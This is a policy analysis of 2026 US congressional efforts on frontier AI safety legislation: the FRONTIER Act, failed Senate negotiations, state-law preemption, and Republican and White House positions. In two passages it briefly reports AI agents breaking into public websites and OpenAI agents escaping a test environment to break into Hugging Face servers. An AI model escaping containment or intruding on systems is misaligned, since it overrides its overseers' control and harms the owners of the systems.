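Republicans in Congress came to require preemption of state laws in return for supporting federal rules. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, with the four members who later joined them on the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those that would be preempted. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

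Obernolte also made a large concession. The president had set up voluntary federal reviews of new models two days earlier, but Obernolte's draft made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The draft hurt Trahan more than it hurt him, at least in public. ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson of Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed it. Giving the industry some of the preemption it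 wanted therefore did not win its support.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act in July. Its narrower preemption covers catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and leaves states their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill lowers that threshold to $50 million over three years but also requires at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, according to PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would therefore cover a company that spends heavily on a dangerous model before it has much to sell.

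These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the new bill the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. Public Knowledge also signed the September letter asking Congress to let states go beyond federal rules. It apparently wanted states to have that freedom in every area but would accept federal rules that states could not exceed in three.

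But those three areas are the core of the state frontier laws, so the revision did least for the laws closest to the bill's own subject. The timing of preemption is another difficulty. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office. The bill gives developers up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. If preemption started on the day the bill became law, neither the state nor the federal rules might be in effect for much of that year.

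Trahan's office chose the people whose praise appears in these releases, but several of them still listed flaws in the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

### A Senate bill that had negotiators but no sponsors

On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill of their own within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

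Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led the talks. Klobuchar's technology antitrust bill had died four years earlier when her own party's leader held no vote on it, but this time the majority leader was helping to write the bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have given developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. In return, the bill would have overridden state AI laws.

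The negotiators were still arguing about who would test the models, and they had not settled how much power the government would have after a model failed. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz preferred what he called "independent judges". A compromise on who does the testing looks possible, since a bill can require both kinds.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that". The bill had not been introduced, so there were no sponsors to count and none who could withdraw.

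Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. In October she published her own framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasted it with the voluntary standards favored by the White House and some Republicans in Congress. Her framework would have a federal standards agency write safety rules for frontier models, then require continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide said Cantwell wanted to turn it into bipartisan legislation. Earlier in the year she had cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, with voluntary testing standards, so she had been willing to accept much weaker requirements to work with a Republican.

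The table shows what each party's negotiators gave up, or would have given up, in the three attempts.

| Proposal | Cost to Democrats | Cost to Republicans | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | States lose power over AI development for three years | Compulsory safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Roll Call |
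| FRONTIER Act, July | States can't add duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | States keep most other powers; the government can suspend a dangerous model | In committee in September | PRIA |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Federal law overrides state AI laws | Duty of care; the government can block a release | No agreement by September 29 | Stan |

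Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had fewer concessions to make to each other, because both wanted compulsory federal testing. Solender reported that in a September letter pressing for a vote on S. 2938, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites. But the bill was in the committee chaired by Cruz, who was working on a different one. Because Hawley and Blumenthal already agree, their alliance is easy to maintain, but it gives other Republicans little reason to join.

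John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass a narrower bill, requiring an AI "kill switch", by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Companies would control the switch, whereas the kill switch bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the government order its use. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame duck session too.

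### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

Republican leaders were by then dismissing the need for a law. On September 13, Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. He signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. (Trahan had promised in June that her draft would avoid "smothering American innovation", so the slogan alone doesn't separate the two sides.)

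Trump went further the next day in a post on his social network. He called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and promised that nobody would stop AI while he was president.

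Trump's post came after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. Those warnings had made several lawmakers more eager to act, but his response made it harder for the Republicans among them to present an AI safety bill as part of the president's agenda. In June, it was still possible to present Obernolte's draft as an answer to the White House's request for a national standard, as Mitchell did in the conservative *Daily Signal*.

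White House adviser David Sacks kept up the opposition after the election. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models. According to Axios, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to get rules written for its own benefit. Sacks was attacking a company's plan rather than the bill from Obernolte, a Republican lawmaker, but the two shared many ideas, including compulsory outside testing.

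### Have Republican sponsors withdrawn?

No Republican sponsor is known to have left any of the three federal frontier AI bills. All three Republicans who released the June draft also introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, despite the objections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's six original sponsors in early September. S. 2938 had gained Blackburn as a sponsor, and Hawley was still demanding a vote on it in September. Moran remained the Republican partner on the kill switch bill.

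| Bill | Republican sponsors at introduction | Republican sponsors at latest count |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | 1 | 2 (June 2026) |
| FRONTIER Act | 3 | 3 (September 2026) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 1 | 1 (September 2026) |

These cosponsor lists are a poor measure of enthusiasm. A cosponsor who wants to leave a bill has to ask the chamber to remove their name, which draws attention, so a nervous Republican is more likely to stop mentioning the bill. The lack of new names is more informative, because adding one is easy. The FRONTIER Act gained none in its first six weeks, although much of that time fell in the August recess. The counts were made before the September warnings from AI company employees, so they don't include any cosponsors who joined in response.

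Republican interest did grow in a less demanding form. Twenty-six House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. The group plans to propose and endorse legislation and to bring in developers and independent experts after serious incidents. Its leaders are Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Seven of the 26 members are Republicans, and Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, found that number surprising given the administration's opposition. The members cited a July incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

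Moran's decision to help lead the caucus two months after the "HOAX" post is the best evidence that the president's opposition had not scared off the existing Republican partners. Still, seven members are only about 3% of House Republicans, and joining a caucus commits nobody to a bill. Because its name includes "innovation", members can also describe it to voters as something other than a campaign for regulation. Another cross-party group, founded in September by Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, is even easier to describe that way because it focuses on small AI businesses, though it also wants to start work on a federal framework.

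### How far has the coalition broken?

Earlier coalitions broke when sponsors withdrew, when other members of a sponsor's party stopped supporting the bill, or when leaders refused to hold a vote. Only the last of these has clearly happened to the AI coalition, and only in the House, where Johnson blocked a vote on the FRONTIER Act before knowing whether it had a majority.

The bill's supporters could not easily have forced Johnson to hold a vote. A discharge petition can begin only after a committee has had a bill for 30 days on which the House meets, and the House had probably not met on that many days between July 23 and the autumn recess. Johnson could therefore delay a vote for those few weeks by not acting. A delay this short is weaker evidence of a broken coalition than the one in 2022, when Klobuchar and her partners waited most of a year for a vote.

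In the Senate, it is more accurate to say that the coalition failed to form than that Republicans deserted it, because the negotiators never reached an agreement. Thune and Cruz may have negotiated partly to look busy at a time of public alarm, and Cruz had already canceled one committee session before August, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. But they could have kept AI off the agenda without spending weeks on a draft, and both were discussing powers over AI companies that the White House did not want. Klobuchar also had demands that she would not drop.

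It is unknown whether ordinary Republican members have stopped supporting AI rules, because neither chamber has voted on any. The 99 to 1 vote showed only that Republicans would protect state laws from a federal ban, and many of them could vote against federal safety rules for the same reason. The tobacco bill lost its Republican supporters between the committee vote and the floor vote, and no federal frontier AI bill has yet had a committee vote.

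The coalition against preemption has held up better, having won twice in 2025. But the FRONTIER Act is harder for it to oppose than a plain ban on state laws, because the act offers federal safety rules in exchange for a narrower ban. This offer has already divided people who were on the same side in 2025. Scott Peters and Subramanyam accepted it, while many other Democrats rejected the first version. Better federal rules can win over more of the old coalition to preemption.

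### Donors or the president?

AI donors and the president opposed many of the same state laws, but they are not necessarily one force. In 2025 they pushed together for preemption and lost twice, which suggests that neither could give orders to Republicans in Congress.

The AI industry and Republican leaders did not want quite the same thing, however. Soon after Leading the Future named Bores as a target, its nonprofit arm began using advertisements to ask Congress for national AI standards. The network's donors wanted a weak federal law to replace strong state ones. By September 2026, Trump was questioning the need for any strong federal law and mocking industry leaders who asked for one. If Republicans had been following only the AI industry's money, Johnson should have been more interested in passing a light national standard than he was.

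The election spending also points away from donors as the direct cause. Leading the Future spent nothing against Republicans in 2026, so Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin had no example of a Republican colleague whom the network had punished over a frontier AI bill. They did have an example of the White House stopping a Republican's bill, in Utah. A Republican who hesitated to join them in September had better reason to fear the president than the super PAC. (Even the president's threat was limited, since he had endorsed Celeste Maloy in June after she fought preemption.)

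The order of events complicates both explanations. Johnson spoke the day before Trump's post, and the disagreements in the Senate talks resurfaced three days before it, so the post can't have caused either. But Republican leaders already knew that the White House preferred voluntary measures. Johnson may have agreed with the president, or have wanted to spare his members a difficult vote just before an election. Donors could also have influenced Trump, or party leaders in private, and the spending records would show neither.

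Democrats provide a better test of donor influence because few of them care what Trump thinks of their bills. If the Democrats whom Leading the Future supported in 2026 oppose strict AI rules in 2027 more often than similar Democrats without its support, Trump's views can't explain the difference. The network chose candidates whose views it liked, so a fair comparison would have to account for their positions before it supported them. Subramanyam is early evidence against strong donor influence. Although the network endorsed him, he called frontier AI "a four-alarm fire" when he cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Lori Trahan's office.

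### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Johnson and Thune will no longer decide which bills get a vote. The easiest way to stop a federal frontier AI bill in 2026 was for a Republican leader to leave it off the schedule. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Solender reported before the election that Lieu had privately urged House Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

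Democrats will still need Republicans. With a Republican vice president to break ties, a Democratic Senate majority means at least 51 seats. If every Democrat supports a bill and all members vote, the number of Republicans it needs is at most:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 72 |
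| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 |

Nine Republican senators might be within reach, but 72 House Republicans is about ten times the number in the new caucus, so in practice an AI law needs Trump's signature. He did not threaten to veto any particular bill in his September post, and he has asked Congress for a national standard that overrides state laws. Preemption may therefore become a condition of his signature, as it was of Obernolte's partnership.

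Democrats could be less willing to make that concession if their party takes control. In 2026, Trahan and Klobuchar needed Republican leaders even to get a hearing, which was a reason to give up some state powers. Democratic committee chairs would not need that help, and groups such as ARI would press them to protect state laws. A Democratic House could easily pass a stricter bill without preemption that then fails in the Senate or is vetoed. But Republicans would have a new reason to cooperate, because members of a minority party get little into law without partners in the majority.

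Every bill that has not passed, including S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, expires when the old Congress ends on January 3. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and recruit cosponsors again. A Republican who signed on in 2026 and regrets it can drop out by not signing again, without publicly withdrawing.
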